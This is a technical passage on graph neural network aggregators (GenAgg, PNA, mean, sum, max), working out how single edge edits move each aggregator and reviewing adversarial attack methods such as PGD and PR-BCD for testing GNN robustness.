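Instead of computing a fixed set of aggregators, a network can learn one. Kortvelesy, Morad and Prorok (2023), in *Generalised f-Mean Aggregation for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced GenAgg, which computes

f⁻¹( n^(a−1) · sum of f(x_i − b·μ) ),

where x_1, …, x_n are the values of one vector entry across the neighbours and μ is their mean. The network learns the function f, an approximate inverse f⁻¹, and the numbers a and b. Particular choices give the familiar aggregators:

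| Aggregator | f(x) | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | x | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | x | 1 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | x² | 0 | 1 |
| Max | e^(px), as p grows without limit | 0 | 0 |

The first entries of v's neighbours are 2, 2, 0 and 4. On these, GenAgg's settings for the maximum give 3.54 with p = 3 and 3.86 with p = 10, and the result approaches the maximum, 4, as p grows. When f(x) = x and b = 0, GenAgg is the mean multiplied by nᵃ, so a acts as a learned degree scaler. Values of a between 0 and 1 give aggregators between the mean and the sum.

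In practice, f and f⁻¹ are two small neural networks trained to undo each other. The function f has only 30 parameters, regardless of the length of the vectors. PNA, by contrast, produces twelve aggregated vectors instead of one, and Kortvelesy and colleagues argue that this can make it need more training data.

The GenAgg paper tested whether the rest of a network can compensate for an unsuitable aggregator. Four-layer networks had to reproduce the output of each of 13 standard aggregators on small random graphs. The correlation with the correct output averaged 0.97 for networks with GenAgg and 0.86 for those with the best alternative, a learnable aggregator that can range from the minimum through the mean to the maximum. The test did not include PNA.

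GenAgg also beat PNA, the mean, the sum and the maximum on four classification benchmarks, including CIFAR10 and MNIST. However, the PNA in this comparison used the scalers 1, n and 1/n instead of its usual logarithmic ones, so the result does not show how GenAgg compares with the original design. Kortvelesy and colleagues also report that GenAgg gave no significant gain on some other datasets, where simple aggregators were sufficient.

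### Re-tests on node classification

The original PNA experiments mostly concerned molecules, images and artificial graphs. Much of the research on edge edits uses node classification on citation networks, where PNA has done poorly. Sharma and Sharma compared PNA with the best of their three GINs on each of 19 datasets. PNA was more accurate on nine, but its accuracy was on average 0.7 percentage points lower across all 19. It was 15.5 points lower on Cora, 12.1 on CiteSeer and 9.1 on PubMed.

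PNA tended to do better where a node's class reveals little about its neighbours' classes. It led by an average of 2.2 points on 12 such datasets and trailed by 5.7 on the other seven. Without the three citation networks, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. Overfitting may explain the citation results, since the standard version of PubMed has only 60 labelled training nodes and PNA has many more weights than a GIN of the same width.

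The comparison is somewhat unfair to PNA, because it sets one model against the best of three and uses the same settings throughout. It is also incomplete, because PNA ran out of memory on three large datasets, two of them Facebook friendship networks. When Sharma and Sharma instead trained PNA on samples of each node's neighbours, it scored lower than the best GIN on all four Facebook networks they could test, by 14.4 points on average. Sampling may have lowered PNA's scores, since the GINs trained on complete neighbourhoods.

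Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz tested combinations of aggregators without training the aggregation. They computed the mean, sum, maximum and minimum of the raw attributes over each node's neighbours, repeated this for neighbours further away, and trained an MLP on the resulting table. They also tried smaller sets of aggregators and chose the best set for each dataset using validation data. Compared with well-tuned graph neural networks on 14 datasets, this method was more accurate on five, about equal on five and less accurate on four, with a large gap only on Minesweeper and Roman-Empire.

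A single aggregator was often enough, most often the mean. On Amazon-Computers and Amazon-Photo, the mean alone beat all four aggregators together, although it had collapsed on both datasets in Sharma and Sharma's GINs. The MLPs used normalisation and those GINs did not, which supports the view that the collapse was a training problem. The best choice still varied by dataset, and the sum did best on CiteSeer and the maximum on Amazon-Ratings. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz therefore see combining aggregators mainly as a way to avoid choosing one in advance, though the larger input can be harder to train on.

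## How far one added or deleted edge moves each aggregator

Retraining makes it hard to separate an aggregator's sensitivity from that of the weights around it. The aggregator alone is easier to analyse, because an edit's effect on its output depends only on the neighbours' values. The formulas below for single edits, PNA's scalers and repeated layers follow from the definitions by short algebra and do not come from a published paper. They treat one attribute at a time, which is enough because all these aggregators process each attribute separately.

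### Inserting a neighbour

Suppose a node has d neighbours whose values have mean μ, and an inserted edge adds a neighbour with value x. The sum changes by x. The mean becomes μ + (x − μ)/(d + 1), so it moves 1/(d + 1) of the way to x. The maximum rises to x if x exceeds it and otherwise stays the same. The minimum falls to x if x is lower and otherwise stays the same.

The standard deviation takes one more step. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and shifting all values by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so we can set μ to zero. The old squares then add up to dσ², and the new mean is x/(d + 1). The new variance is (dσ² + x²)/(d + 1) − x²/(d + 1)². Collecting terms and undoing the shift gives

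new variance = dσ²/(d + 1) + d(x − μ)²/(d + 1)².

A node with neighbour values {0, 1, 1, 2} has d = 4, μ = 1 and σ² = 0.5. Adding a neighbour with value 6 raises the variance to 0.4 + 4 = 4.4. The table also covers an ordinary neighbour with value 1 and a neighbour with value 0.

| Aggregator | Before | Insert 6 | Insert 1 | Insert 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
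| Max | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Min | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 2.10 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The median does not move, so researchers have proposed it as a robust aggregator. The edit involving the ordinary neighbour changes only the sum, the edit involving the zero-valued neighbour changes only the mean, and neither changes the maximum.

The standard deviation rises when the new neighbour lies more than σ√((d + 1)/d) from the mean, here 0.79, and falls when it lies closer. For a distant neighbour, the second term dominates and the standard deviation becomes roughly |x − μ|·√d/(d + 1). This is √d times the distance the mean moves, so at high degrees a single outlier affects the standard deviation much more than the mean.

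### Deleting a neighbour

If deleting an edge removes a neighbour with value y, the sum changes by −y. The mean moves away from y, to μ − (y − μ)/(d − 1). The maximum changes only if y was the unique largest value, in which case it drops to the second largest. Similarly, the minimum changes only if y was the unique smallest value, in which case it rises to the second smallest. The variance becomes dσ²/(d − 1) − d(y − μ)²/(d − 1)².

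The next table shows the effect of deleting an edge at the same node, then of adding or deleting one at a node of degree 100 whose neighbours have the same mix of values: 25 zeros, 50 ones and 25 twos.

| Aggregator | Degree 4, before | Delete a 2 | Degree 100, before | Insert 6 | Delete a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 100 | 106 | 98 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Max | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
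| Min | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A high degree protects the mean against both edits and the standard deviation against most of the insertion's effect. It protects the maximum against the deletion, because 24 other neighbours still have the value 2, but it does not protect the maximum against the insertion. The sum moves by the same amount at both degrees, although 6 is a small change relative to 100.

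Deleting a neighbour moves the mean further than inserting one at the same distance from the mean, because the distance is divided by d − 1 instead of d + 1. But the adversary can delete only existing neighbours, and none of them lies further than σ√(d − 1) from the mean, because the variance formula would otherwise give a negative variance. One deletion can therefore move the mean by at most σ/√(d − 1), which is 0.41 at the node of degree 4, while an insertion has no such limit.

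These deletion formulas apply only to nodes with at least two neighbours. Deleting the edge to a node's only neighbour leaves an empty multiset, for which Liu and colleagues set the aggregated vector to zero. If that neighbour had the value 5, the sum, mean and maximum all drop from 5 to 0.

### Three ways to measure the same edit

A more general treatment gives an independent check on the insertion formulas. Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks for Sets*, ask which aggregators are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output never moves more than L times as far as the input, for some fixed number L. The answer depends on how one measures the distance between two multisets. They consider three distances:

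- The earth mover's distance gives each multiset a total weight of 1, divided equally among its elements, and measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other.
- The matching distance pairs off elements, adds up the distances within pairs, and counts each leftover element by its length.
- The Hausdorff distance looks for the element that is furthest from its nearest counterpart in the other multiset, and takes that distance.

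When neighbourhoods can differ in size, each aggregator is Lipschitz continuous with respect to only one of three distances. For the mean it is the earth mover's distance and for the sum it is the matching distance, both with a Lipschitz constant of 1. For the maximum it is the Hausdorff distance, with a constant equal to the square root of the number of dimensions in the vectors.

Inserting 6 into {0, 1, 1, 2} gives values of 1, 6 and 4 for the three distances. The mean, sum and maximum move by exactly these amounts, so the example reaches all three limits. The aggregators have no general ranking here, because an edit can be small by one distance and large by another. An edge budget matches none of the three distances, since it counts every insertion as one edit regardless of the new neighbour's value.

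The result for the sum may not hold if the network applies a transformation with a bias to the neighbours' vectors before summing them. A neighbour with a zero vector adds nothing to a plain sum, but the bias can make that vector nonzero. Inserting 0 in the example left the plain sum unchanged, but it can affect a GIN, whose later layers sum the outputs of MLPs.

Nikolentzos and Skianis also tested trained networks, but on sets rather than graphs. They added one point to each test shape in ModelNet40, a collection of 3D shapes represented as sets of points. The added point was the one furthest from the origin in the whole collection. Accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points with mean aggregation and by 20.1 with max. This test resembles inserting an edge, except that no attack algorithm chose the point to suit the network. They then added random noise between 0 and 0.2 to every entry of every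 word vector in a set of film reviews. This time the mean lost more accuracy than the max, 13.6 points compared with 4.8. They did not run either test with sum aggregation.

### PNA's scalers and its twelve outputs

An edit also affects PNA through its degree scalers. Inserting an edge increases the amplifying scaler from log(d + 1)/δ to log(d + 2)/δ, a factor of log(d + 2)/log(d + 1), whatever the new neighbour's value. The attenuating scaler shrinks by the same factor.

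| Degree before insertion | Growth of the amplifying scaler | Growth of the degree itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 100% |
| 4 | 11% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1% |

The last column gives the growth of a linear scaler, which turns a mean into a sum. The logarithm reduces this effect but does not remove it. When a neighbour with the value 1 joins {0, 1, 1, 2}, the unscaled mean stays at 1, but with δ = 1 the amplified mean rises from 1.61 to 1.79 and the attenuated mean falls from 0.62 to 0.56. An adversary can therefore shift part of PNA's output by connecting a node to ordinary neighbours. A defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes, such as the Jaccard method that Chen and colleagues used as a baseline, would not necessarily remove these edges.

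In an evasion attack δ stays fixed, because it comes from the training set. A poisoning attack can also change δ, which slightly rescales the vectors of every node. Deleting a node's last edge reduces its degree to zero, where log(d + 1) is zero and the attenuating scaler would divide by zero. Corso and colleagues define the scalers only for positive degrees, so an implementation needs a separate rule for this case.

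Inserting 6 has the following effect on all twelve outputs, again with δ = 1. The figures omit a tiny constant that Corso and colleagues add inside the standard deviation to keep it differentiable.

| Aggregator | Unscaled | Amplified | Attenuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 → 2 | 1.61 → 3.58 | 0.62 → 1.12 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 → 2.10 | 1.14 → 3.76 | 0.44 → 1.17 |
| Max | 2 → 6 | 3.22 → 10.75 | 1.24 → 3.35 |
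| Min | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The amplified maximum moves by 7.5, more than the plain sum's 6. At the node of degree 100, with the same δ, the amplified maximum moves by 18.5, because the scaler is larger there and no averaging offsets it.

Concatenation preserves the change in every entry, so the joined list moves at least as far as its most sensitive entry. In this example, the three versions of the maximum account for 84% of the squared distance. Adding the median to the list would not reduce that distance, because the maximum would still be there.

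The linear transformation that follows can suppress the disturbance. It multiplies each of the twelve aggregated vectors by its own block of weights and adds the results, so a block of zeros removes its vector, and changes in different vectors can cancel in the sum. But training on unedited graphs has no particular tendency to produce such weights. If the maximum helps to classify clean nodes, the network will probably use it. PNA's sensitivity therefore depends on the trained weights as well as the aggregators.

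### How changes compound over layers

The effect of an edit also depends on what later layers do with it. Suppose a node t has four neighbours, each of which also has degree 4 and counts t among its neighbours, with no other edges among the five. An edit moves t's vector by one unit in the first layer. Leaving out the weights and σ, and counting only this one disturbance, the next two layers do the following:

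| Aggregator | Change at each neighbour, layer 2 | Change back at t, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 4 |
| Mean | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Max | at most 1 | at most 1 |

The sum adds the contributions from every path the disturbance travels along, and the mean averages them. The maximum never enlarges a change in any entry, though it can pass one on in full. The inserted neighbour is still present in layers 2 and 3, so it disturbs t again in each of them.

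Weights can reverse these differences between aggregators, since a large matrix after a mean also amplifies changes. For networks with one MLP before the aggregator and one after it, Nikolentzos and Skianis bound the total movement by the product of the Lipschitz constants of the two MLPs and the aggregator. On ModelNet40, their bounds were close to the actual movements for the mean but very loose for the maximum, so this product can greatly overstate how fragile a max network is.

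Liu and colleagues computed limits of this kind for trained three-layer networks on Cora, allowing one edge deletion. With sum aggregation, each entry of a node's vector was guaranteed to stay within a range whose average width was 0.58 after the first layer, 7.46 after the second and 91.94 after the third. The calculation takes the worst case separately at each node, so a single deletion may never cause changes that large.

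### The breakdown point

The formulas above require a value for the new neighbour, but an aggregator's breakdown point can be found without one. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can push the aggregator's output arbitrarily far. The measure comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that tolerate bad data.

Chen and colleagues apply the breakdown point to inserted edges. If m new neighbours join n existing ones, the corrupted fraction is m/(n + m). A single inserted neighbour can break the sum, mean, maximum and standard deviation, because they all grow without limit as its value x does. Their breakdown point is therefore 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible value, which is 1/5 for {0, 1, 1, 2}. The minimum breaks when x falls without limit, unless σ has already removed negative values, in which case an insertion can lower the minimum only to zero.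 The median's breakdown point is 1/2, because breaking it takes at least as many inserted neighbours as original ones.

*Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) uses a version of the breakdown point in which the adversary replaces m of the n values. The mean's breakdown point is then 1/n, which approaches zero as the neighbourhood grows, and the best achievable value is again about one half.

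The sum, mean and maximum all have the same breakdown point, yet inserting a neighbour with value 6 at the node of degree 100 moves them by 6, 0.05 and 4. By this measure, high-degree nodes are also the most fragile, because one neighbour is a smaller fraction of 101 than of 5, even though a finite new value hardly moves the mean there.

Structural edits cannot introduce unlimited values, because the adversary can only connect a node to other nodes in the graph, whose attributes are fixed. If every attribute lies between 0 and 1, such as one recording whether a paper contains a certain word, one insertion in the first layer changes the sum or the maximum by at most 1 and the mean by at most 1/(d + 1). Both papers acknowledge this limit. Chen and colleagues argue that connecting a sufficiently different node is enough to cause the damage, and Geisler and colleagues treat the unlimited case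 as a worst-case analysis to accompany tests with real edits.

The available nodes can be different enough for a single edit to flip a prediction. The exhaustive search by Chen and colleagues found such an edit for a Cora node of degree 12, even though every node within two steps of it belonged to the same class. The GCN's weighting may be part of the reason. A node with only one neighbour has a neighbourhood of three, including itself, after it gains an edge to the target. If the target's neighbourhood then has twelve members, the new neighbour's vector gets the weight 1/√(3·12) = 1/6, twice the 1/12 it would get in a plain mean.

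Geisler and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a trained network and edges chosen by Nettack, the attack algorithm of Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann. At the node they plot, the aggregated vector left the region spanned by the original neighbours once about 25% of the inputs were adversarial. In the running example, adding one neighbour with the value 6 moves the mean to 2, the edge of the original range, and adding a second moves it to 2.67, outside it. Geisler and colleagues also use the maxbias curve, which gives the largest possible shift for each corrupted fraction, not just the fraction at which the shift becomes unlimited.

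The definition does not apply to deletion, because removing some of a node's neighbours cannot push a mean to infinity. Chen and colleagues think this explains their finding that one insertion could flip far more nodes than one deletion. The bound σ/√(d − 1) partly supports them, since it limits how far a deletion can move the mean even when the values are finite. But the adversary also had far more insertions to choose from, and their count does not separate the effect of having more choices from the effect of each edit. Their version of Cora has about two edges per node, so a typical target offers about four deletions and nearly 2,500 insertions.

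### Is the mean the safest of the three?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Defense Framework for Graph Neural Network* that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed makes only small changes, and that the mean is "less sensitive to the small-scale modification" than the sum or the maximum. They reasoned informally that a large value from a new neighbour of another class can become the maximum and distort the sum, whereas the mean dilutes it.

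Adding an outlier with the value 6 moves the mean by 1, the maximum by 4 and the sum by 6. Not every edit moves all three. A new neighbour with the value 2 would move the mean by 0.2 and leave the maximum unchanged, and one with the value 0 would move the mean but not the sum.

A larger movement also does not by itself make the sum less robust. If the final layer has no bias and no term for the node's own vector, then with the same weights its scores under the sum are d times its scores under the mean. Both networks therefore predict the same class for any neighbourhood with at least one node, and they are equally robust to every edit that leaves at least one neighbour. Any difference in robustness must come from the omitted terms, earlier layers or the weights that training produces.

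Wang and colleagues supported the claim with experiments that used Nettack to attack GCN and GraphSAGE with each aggregator. The mean versions did best, measured by the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. The social network PolBlogs was hard to attack, which they attribute to its high average degree. Its 1,222 nodes have about 27 neighbours each, compared with about six in their version of Cora, so adding a neighbour whose features are equally far from the current mean moves that mean about a quarter as far.

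The protection was weak against larger edit budgets. In another experiment, Nettack could make two more edits than the target had neighbours. A GCN that used the mean and had two other architectural changes classified only 15% of the Cora targets correctly, compared with 1% for the ordinary GCN. With that many edits, inserted neighbours can outnumber the original ones, and the mean then mostly reflects the adversary's choices.

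Liu and colleagues later found the reverse ranking for edge deletions on several datasets, with mean networks less robust than sum or max networks. The deletion formulas may explain why max networks were more robust than mean networks. Removing a neighbour shifts the mean in every entry where that neighbour differs from the average, but it changes the maximum only in entries where that neighbour alone had the largest value. The formulas don't explain the result for sum networks as simply, because a deletion changes the sum wherever the removed value is not zero.

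## Measuring robustness with attacks

The formulas for single edits do not reveal whether a trained network's predictions change. Researchers usually find out by attacking the network. An attack algorithm looks for the most damaging graph within the budget, so it tries to solve

maximise L(f(G̃), y) over all graphs G̃ in Q(G).

Here f is the network, y contains the correct classes, and L is a loss that grows as the predictions get worse. For a single target node, L can be the negative of the target's margin. For an attack on the whole graph, the natural choice is the share of nodes the network misclassifies.

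In a poisoning attack, f itself depends on the edited graph. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, describe two strategies. The first runs an evasion attack and then trains a network on the edited graph. The second calculates how training responds to each edge, and almost always does more damage.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Suppose a network classifies 80% of nodes correctly on the clean graph, and the worst graph that an attack finds lowers this to 65%. Accuracy on the worst graph in Q(G) is then at most 65%, and it could be 40% if the attack missed a more damaging set of edits. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robustness, and a lower bound requires a proof. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) note in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that their attacks come with no guarantee of how close they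 get to the true worst case.

Attack results are hard to compare across aggregators. If a max network keeps 70% accuracy under an attack and a mean network keeps 65%, the max network may be more robust, or the attack algorithm may be worse at finding edits that harm it, in which case a better attack could reverse the ranking.

### Projected gradient descent

In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) turned the search over graphs into a search over continuous variables. Each pair of nodes gets a variable s. If s = 1, the attack edits the pair, inserting the edge if it is absent and deleting it if it is present. If s = 0, the pair is unchanged. During the search, s can take any value from 0 to 1, so edges can be fractional, with weight s for an absent edge and 1 − s for an existing one.

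If the loss changes smoothly with these weights, it has a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each s increases. The algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves every s a small step in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, it brings the variables back within the budget by subtracting the same number μ from all of them, then setting negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. It chooses μ so that the resulting total equals Δ, or uses μ = 0 if the total is within the budget without the subtraction.

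Suppose Δ = 1 and a step leaves four variables at 1.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Subtracting μ = 0.45 and setting negative values to 0 gives 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. The subtraction makes the candidate edits compete, since an edit whose weight the gradient step doesn't increase loses weight in every round.

At the end, the algorithm draws several ordinary graphs, treating each variable s as the probability of editing the corresponding pair. In the example, a draw has a 56% chance of containing only the first edit, a 6% chance of only the second, a 19% chance of neither and a 19% chance of both. The algorithm discards draws with both edits because they exceed the budget. From the rest, it keeps the graph with the highest loss.

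Fractional edges only approximate real ones. If the node with neighbour values {0, 1, 1, 2} gains a neighbour with value 6 at weight s, its weighted mean is (4 + 6s)/(4 + s). The derivative at s = 0 is 1.25, but inserting the whole edge raises the mean by only 1. The error is small here, but its size depends on the aggregator.

### PR-BCD

PGD needs a variable for every pair of nodes. According to Geisler and colleagues, this takes around 20 GB of memory on PubMed, with its 19,717 nodes. On the citation graph arXiv, with 169,343 nodes, a full table of node pairs would take 115 GB before the attack even started. Their alternative, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on a small random selection of pairs at a time:

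1. Draw a random block of b node pairs and set their variables to zero.
2. Compute the gradient for these pairs only and take a step.
3. Project the variables back to the budget, as in PGD.
4. Replace the unpromising pairs with new random ones. If more than half of the variables are above zero, this means the lowest half of the block. Otherwise it means every pair whose variable is zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then stop replacing pairs and refine the remaining ones with smaller steps.
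6. Draw ordinary graphs from the probabilities and keep the worst one that respects the budget.

The memory PR-BCD needs depends on b instead of the number of node pairs. On a small graph, it was still about as strong as PGD. On Cora ML, a version of Cora with about 2,800 nodes, edits equal to 10% of the edges lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2% with PGD and to 64.5% with PR-BCD. On a graph of 2.4 million products, PR-BCD needed to change only about 2% of the edges to push accuracy below 60%.

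Block size matters more on large graphs, where a small block leaves many pairs untested. Geisler and colleagues found that running more rounds can make up for a small block. An attack that works well on Cora may therefore be too weak on a larger graph with the same settings, making the network look more robust than it is.

Greedy attacks, such as Nettack, choose one edit at a time, so one run also gives an attack for every smaller budget. For example, the first three edits of a five-edit attack are a three-edit attack. However, Mujkanovic and colleagues note that greedy attacks tend to be weaker.

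### Spending the budget on the right nodes

The share of misclassified nodes changes only when a prediction flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient-based attacks therefore use a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Choosing one is fairly easy for a single target node, because any loss that keeps lowering the node's margin works. In an attack on the whole graph, all nodes share one budget of edge edits, and the surrogate determines which nodes the edits target.

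Consider three nodes in a task with two classes. The network gives their correct classes the probabilities 0.9, 0.55 and 0.05, so it already misclassifies the last one. The best use of a small budget is probably the node at 0.55. The table shows how strongly each surrogate pushes on the difference between a node's two scores:

| Surrogate loss | Node at 0.9 | Node at 0.55 | Node at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
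| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Tanh margin | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. An attack that maximizes it gives the most weight to nodes that are already misclassified. Geisler and colleagues often saw this loss rise without a fall in accuracy when attacking large graphs. The Carlini–Wagner loss, which comes from attacks on image classifiers, ignores misclassified nodes but gives all others equal weight. In the worst case, the attack uses all its allowed edge edits on confidently classified nodes without changing any of their predicted classes.

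Geisler and colleagues proposed the other two. Masked cross-entropy counts only the nodes that the network still classifies correctly. In a greedy attack on PubMed, it lowered accuracy about twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy. It hardly helped in PGD, possibly because of the projection. Once a node flips to a wrong class, the gradient stops increasing the weights of its edits, but the projection keeps subtracting μ from them, so the node can flip back. The tanh margin is the hyperbolic tangent of the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. It avoids this problem because it still has a small gradient after a node flips, which moves the node a safe distance from the boundary.

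A poor surrogate loss can also distort comparisons between aggregators. An attack using cross-entropy can waste edge edits on nodes that are already misclassified, and a less accurate network has more of them. That network may therefore lose less accuracy under attack than a better one, even if it is no harder to fool.

### Why max and min are hard to attack

Gradient attacks need a network whose output responds smoothly to edge weights. Sum, mean and standard deviation have natural weighted versions, and PNA's scalers can use the total weight of a node's edges as its degree. The gradient of the standard deviation can become extremely large when all neighbours are equal. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that numerical problems like this can weaken an attack, and usually fixed them by limiting the values involved.

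The maximum is harder to attack using gradients. One could multiply each neighbour's value by its edge weight before taking the maximum. For neighbours with values {0, 1, 1, 2} and a candidate with value 6 and edge weight s, the result is the larger of 2 and 6s, which stays at 2 until s exceeds one third. The gradient at s = 0 is therefore zero, so an attack that starts there gets no signal to insert the edge, although doing so would triple the maximum. Taking the unweighted maximum over all neighbours with positive weight does not help, because the output jumps to 6 as soon as s is positive and has no useful gradient on either side of the jump.

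An attack can miss effective deletions in a similar way. If the neighbours' values are {0, 1, 2, 2}, deleting either neighbour with the value 2 leaves the maximum at 2, but deleting both lowers it to 1. An algorithm that tests one deletion at a time finds no improvement and may stop, even if its budget allows two deletions.

Later layers make the problem worse. In each entry, the maximum passes gradient back only to the neighbour with the largest value. If an edit two steps away affects one of the other neighbours, the gradient for that entry is zero, even if a large enough change would make that neighbour the new maximum. The gradient rarely vanishes completely, because different neighbours may have the largest value in different entries, but it can still be too weak or point to the wrong edits. The same applies to the minimum. In PNA, the mean and standard deviation still supply gradients,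 but these reflect only part of the damage an edit would do.

Heijmans and colleagues therefore replace the maximum and minimum during the search with a weighted log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation. A common way to write such an approximation for the maximum is

smooth max = (1/t) · log(sum of w_i · e^(t·x_i)),

where x_i is a neighbour's value, w_i is the weight of its edge, and a larger t gives a closer approximation. GenAgg represents the maximum in nearly the same way. For the minimum, one reverses the signs of the values, applies the formula and reverses the sign of the result. With t = 1, the gradients for candidate neighbours of {0, 1, 1, 2} are:

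| Value of the candidate | Change in max if inserted | Gradient of the weighted max at s = 0 | Gradient of the smooth max at s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 29.2 |

The smooth version ranks the candidates correctly. It also gives both tied neighbours in {0, 1, 2, 2} the same nonzero gradient, so the attack can lower their weights together.

A larger t brings the smooth maximum closer to the true maximum but can make some gradients very large. For {0, 1, 1, 2}, whose true maximum is 2, the smooth maximum is 2.63 with t = 1 and 2.03 with t = 3. With t = 3, however, the gradient for the candidate with the value 6 grows to about 49,000 and dominates the others. One remedy is to limit the size of gradients, which Mujkanovic and colleagues sometimes found helpful.

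Smoothing also exaggerates the effect of fractional edges. With t = 1, half an edge to the neighbour with the value 6 causes 81% of the movement that the whole edge would cause, compared with 56% for the weighted mean. An attack on a max network may therefore spread its budget over many half-edges that together seem to do great damage, then lose much of that effect when it samples graphs in which each edge is either present or absent.

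For this reason, attacks should use the substitute only to search for edits. Heijmans and colleagues use the exact maximum and minimum on the graphs they sample, and Mujkanovic and colleagues likewise insist on testing the final edits against the complete, unaltered model. A flaw in the approximation can then make the attack miss harmful edits, but it cannot make a failed attack look successful.

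When the budget is one edit, one can often test every possible edit, as Chen and colleagues did for the GCN. If the gradient attack flips far fewer nodes than this exhaustive search, its gradients are misleading. For larger budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest a greedy attack that tries every possible next edit and needs no gradients, though it would still miss the pair of deletions in {0, 1, 2, 2}.

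### Three measures of robustness

For attacks on the whole graph, researchers usually report accuracy as a function of the budget, which is often a percentage of the graph's edges. For attacks on single nodes, they report the share of targets whose predictions flip at a given budget, normally counting only targets that the network classified correctly before the attack.

Attacks can also measure how many edits each node withstands. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines an attack as the search for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The number of edits in that change is the node's smallest successful budget. If an attack succeeds with three edits, the true minimum is three or fewer. The smallest budgets also determine the share of nodes flipped at each budget Δ. If five nodes have smallest budgets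 of 1, 1, 2, 4 and more than 5, the attack flips 40% of them at Δ = 1, 60% at Δ = 2 and 80% at Δ = 4.

Which aggregator looks more robust can depend on how the attack budget scales with node degree. If an adversary adds k neighbours with value x to a node of degree d whose existing neighbours have mean μ, the mean moves by k(x − μ)/(d + k). With μ = 1, x = 6 and a fixed budget of four edits, it moves by 2.5 at degree 4 and by 0.19 at degree 100. If the budget equals the node's degree, as in the single-node attacks of Mujkanovic and colleagues, the mean moves by 2.5 at both nodes. The maximum reaches 6 after one insertion in every case. At high-degree nodes, the mean's advantage over the maximum is therefore much larger under a fixed budget than under a proportional one.

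### Controls for comparing aggregators

Differences in clean accuracy can make a worse network look more robust. Suppose an attack lowers one network's accuracy from 80% to 60% and another's from 70% to 58%. The second loses less accuracy, but the first is more accurate both before and after the attack. Comparisons are clearest between networks with about the same clean accuracy. When that isn't possible, a curve of accuracy against the number of edits, starting from zero, is more informative than the drop alone. Tests on single nodes should use targets that all the networks classify correctly, since otherwise each network would be tested on a different set.

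Training is random too, so two aggregators may differ no more than two training runs with the same aggregator. Ngo and colleagues averaged over five splits of each dataset into training and test nodes, with three runs per split. On artificial graphs, Heijmans and colleagues trained three models and ran the attack three times on each. On their payment data, they trained one model per dataset and repeated only the attack, so the spread of those results reflects variation in the search but not in training. In poisoning tests, retraining on the unedited graph is a useful baseline because a new random start can change some predictions even without edits.

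Comparing an attack with random edits of the same budget shows how much of the damage comes from careful targeting. Both methods must get the same number of attempts, because the worst of 50 random graphs does more harm than a typical one. Heijmans and colleagues therefore keep the worst of 25 or 50 graphs both for their attack and for random rewiring. If an attack barely beats random edits, the network may be robust or the search may have failed.

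Results should also be separated by node degree. A common procedure, which Ngo and colleagues trace to Nettack, targets ten nodes with the largest margins, ten with the smallest and twenty chosen at random. This can leave out most high-degree nodes, on which sum, mean and max differ most. Ngo and colleagues instead use 50 targets per experiment, including the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest degrees and the ten with the lowest.

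### Adaptive and transferred attacks

The most important control is to design the attack for the network under test. An adaptive attack does this using full knowledge of the network, including any defence. A transferred attack reuses edits found on a different network, often an ordinary GCN, without changing them. Transferred attacks are realistic, but they test only a narrow set of edits.

A small example shows how transfer can favour an aggregator. Suppose a target has three neighbours with the vector (0, 0) and one with (2, 2), and the score of the wrong class is the sum of the two aggregated entries. The adversary may add one neighbour, with the vector (2, 2) or (3, 0).

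| Aggregator | Score before | Add (2, 2) | Add (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Max | 4 | 4 | 5 |

An attack on the mean network would select (2, 2), which has no effect on the max network. The max network would then seem robust only because the attack did not include (3, 0). Edits from a GCN may also favour low-degree neighbours, because a GCN's weighting gives them more influence, even when the network under test does not.

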